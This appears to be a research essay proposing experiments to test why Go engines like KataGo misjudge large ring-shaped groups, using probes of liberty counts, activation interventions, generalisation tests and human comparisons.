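Wu's tests of ring positions on other engines suggest that engines misjudge rings even when no attacker is playing. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team behind the attack also mentions a video in which the Chinese engines Golaxy and FineArt misjudge such positions. But people who knew of the weakness chose these examples, and nobody seems to have reported how many rings the engines judged correctly. A fair sample might show a much lower error rate than these examples suggest.

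Professional games may not provide enough rings. If rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, as Wu estimates, 100,000 games would contain fewer than a hundred. Professionals also tend to settle dangerous positions quickly, so many of these rings may be obviously safe or dead, and an engine could judge them correctly without counting. The random sample avoids this problem but will include positions that no sensible game would reach.

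A high error rate would refute the strict adversarial-example reading but not the looser one, which also allows for natural adversarial examples.

### Do group, liberties and capture agree?

A player who knows that two stones belong to the same group will count the same number of liberties for both. If that number falls to one and the group cannot escape, the player will expect a capture. Probes could check whether KataGo's network also encodes the same liberty count for both stones and an expected capture in that situation.

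Researchers would train three probes on the activations of a single layer. The first would estimate whether two stones belong to the same group, the second how many liberties the group at a given point has, and the third whether the opponent can capture that group soon. Researchers would train the probes on groups of every shape except large loops, then apply them to large loops.

Suppose a ring of 30 stones has six liberties and cannot escape capture. The faulty-counting reading predicts a wrong count within a connected set of concepts. For example, the liberty probe might give 16 at every stone, and the capture probe would accordingly show no danger. The missing-concept reading predicts contradictions between the probes. The liberty probe might give three on the north side and nine on the south side even though the group probe puts both sides in one group, or it might give the correct six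 everywhere while the capture probe still shows no danger. If all three probes were right and KataGo still played elsewhere, that would be the best evidence yet for the strict adversarial-example reading.

A retrained KataGo sometimes put its own ring in atari and still didn't treat it as lost. This is a contradiction between the network's input and its output, but it doesn't show where the connection between them fails. Ju and colleagues measured how well their networks predicted the fate of rings and how often those networks lost from the same positions. They report only averages, so we can't tell whether each network lost the particular rings it had misjudged.

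The probes are the main source of doubt. A probe that has never trained on loops may fail on them even if the network's own count is correct. Training it on loops creates a different problem, because the probe may then learn to work out the count from the stones by itself. Training the same probes on a network with random weights would show how well they perform without anything the network has learned. Leela Zero would be a better first subject than KataGo because its input contains no liberty counts that a probe could copy.

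### Changing the count inside the network

If the probes find something that looks like a liberty count, researchers can then change it and see whether the engine plays differently. Suppose a ring with six liberties is in a race against a group with ten, one move would still save the ring, and the network's internal count for the ring is 16. Researchers would lower that count to six and leave the other activations unchanged. If the network depends on the count, its forecast should become worse for the ring's owner and its policy output should favour the saving move.

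Conversely, raising the count of an open loop from six to 16 should make KataGo neglect a group that it would normally defend. The output should change at roughly the point where the internal count passes ten and the outcome of the race reverses. That result would be much harder to dismiss than a forecast that merely gets worse.

Under the other two readings, this should fail in different ways. If the engine relies on many narrow patterns, changing one number may correct its play for some rings but not others. If the count is already six, it needs no correction, and researchers would have to look for what keeps it from affecting the move.

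Nobody seems to have tried any of this on rings. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels they found in layer 26, but those channels may only track who is winning. Changing them could make KataGo predict a worse result for itself without making it any better at judging the ring. KataGo's prediction of who will own each point could help check for this, because a real correction should change the predicted ownership of the ring and the stones around it, but not the predicted outcome of an unrelated fight on the other side of the board.

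A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the network might store the count in several places or the researchers might have changed something that only correlates with it. They should therefore first try the method on large groups without loops, where KataGo's judgement is good, and confirm that changing the count affects its play.

### Training on some loops and testing on others

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested whether small networks learn a general rule for forced moves or only the shapes they train on. They used the AlphaZero method for Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. In some training runs, a handwritten module steered the search towards urgent moves, which captured or rescued a group in atari in Go and completed or blocked a row in Gomoku. The researchers then switched the module off and checked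 how often each engine found a necessary defence.

With the module switched off, the Go engines found the move in 33.8% of positions if the module had forced such moves during training, and in 0.6% if they had trained without it. So the engines trained with the module had learned something they could use without it. Switching it back on raised their success rate to nearly 100%.

Li and colleagues report their test on unfamiliar shapes only for Gomoku. On new examples of familiar kinds of position, the engine trained with the module found the defence 17.3 percentage points more often than the engine trained without it. On kinds that neither had trained on, the advantage shrank to 1.3 points (67 correct answers out of 1,500, against 48). With the module on, the engines solved 1,461 of these 1,500 positions, so the positions were solvable. Li and colleagues call what the networks learned "motif-level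 rather than rule-level".

This study doesn't test the engines in dispute either. The Go networks were tiny and had played only about 1,300 games, and the Gomoku comparison comes from a single set of training runs. The results aren't direct evidence of whether a strong engine that can capture one shape of group can also capture another. But the design is worth copying, because the researchers separated the kinds of position before training and used an independent program to list every correct move.

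Researchers could start from KataGo's June 2022 network, which had not yet trained on handwritten ring positions. They would train copies on one kind of ring, such as a medium-sized, solidly connected ring around a small living group, then test them on rings that differ from that kind in one respect, in two, and so on. They would choose the training and test rings using Wu's list of the ways rings vary.

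If all loops improved together, training would probably have replaced the running sum with a correct count. If the gains faded as the differences added up, the result would be harder to interpret, because the gains could come from narrow patterns or from corrections added to the sum. Repeating the threshold test on the retrained network could distinguish these two explanations. If the thresholds for unfamiliar rings still followed the pattern of engine A, the network would still contain the running sum, with corrections added to it.

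The strict adversarial-example reading predicts that the gains will carry over to rings that nobody has selected, but that a newly trained adversary will still find exceptions. The failed defences provide evidence only about the second prediction, because researchers tested them mostly against adversaries and not on a random sample of rings.

Wu noticed that KataGo was slower to learn some kinds of ring than others. Another commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined an engine that learns to handle rings in the top left corner, then loses to rings in the top right, and forgets how to handle the first kind while learning the second. The retrained engines don't seem to behave like this, since they kept beating the earlier adversaries. KataGo also averages its policy output over rotations and reflections of the board by default, according to Wang and colleagues, so it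 should treat the four corners alike. A corner still differs from the middle of a side, so location should be one of the features that the test varies.

A confound remains even with the older network, because nobody knows exactly which rings appeared in its millions of games of self-play. A kind of ring that seems new may have appeared in some of them.

### The same positions for people

The missing-concept argument depends on the assumption that people who know the rules of capture can apply them to rings without special practice. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* claims that an amateur can defend correctly "virtually 100% of the time". This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment with people, and an amateur may have more experience than a beginner.

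Researchers could show the pairs of open and closed loops to people who learned the rules that day, players with a few months' experience and strong amateurs. Each person would say whether the surrounding group survives and where they would play. Beginners will get many capturing races wrong whether or not there is a loop, so the difference between their scores on open and closed loops matters more than the scores themselves.

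If beginners did equally well on both, the comparison between engines and people would be much better supported. If beginners found closed loops harder but experienced players did not, then people would also need some practice with loops, and the engines' failure would be weaker evidence that they lack a concept. Some beginners may even make the mistake that Wu attributes to the networks, because someone who counts by following a large loop with a finger can forget where they started and count a few liberties twice.

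People can also find the right move for the wrong reason. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that beginners often rush to capture stones that are already dead, which may save a ring they didn't know was in danger. It therefore defines a human-robust engine by comparison with a person who makes better decisions "consistently and intentionally". Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an early snapshot of KataGo, which made so many needless defensive moves when far ahead that it often saved the threatened group by accident.

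The test should therefore include rings that are already safe, with a large gain available elsewhere, so that anyone who always defends will score badly. It could also ask people to mark the liberties they counted. Because KataGo's network evaluates a position in one pass, while a person may count for a minute, the test could also vary thinking time. Half the participants could see each board for only a few seconds, and their results could be compared with the network alone. The others could take as long as they liked and be compared with the engine when it searches.
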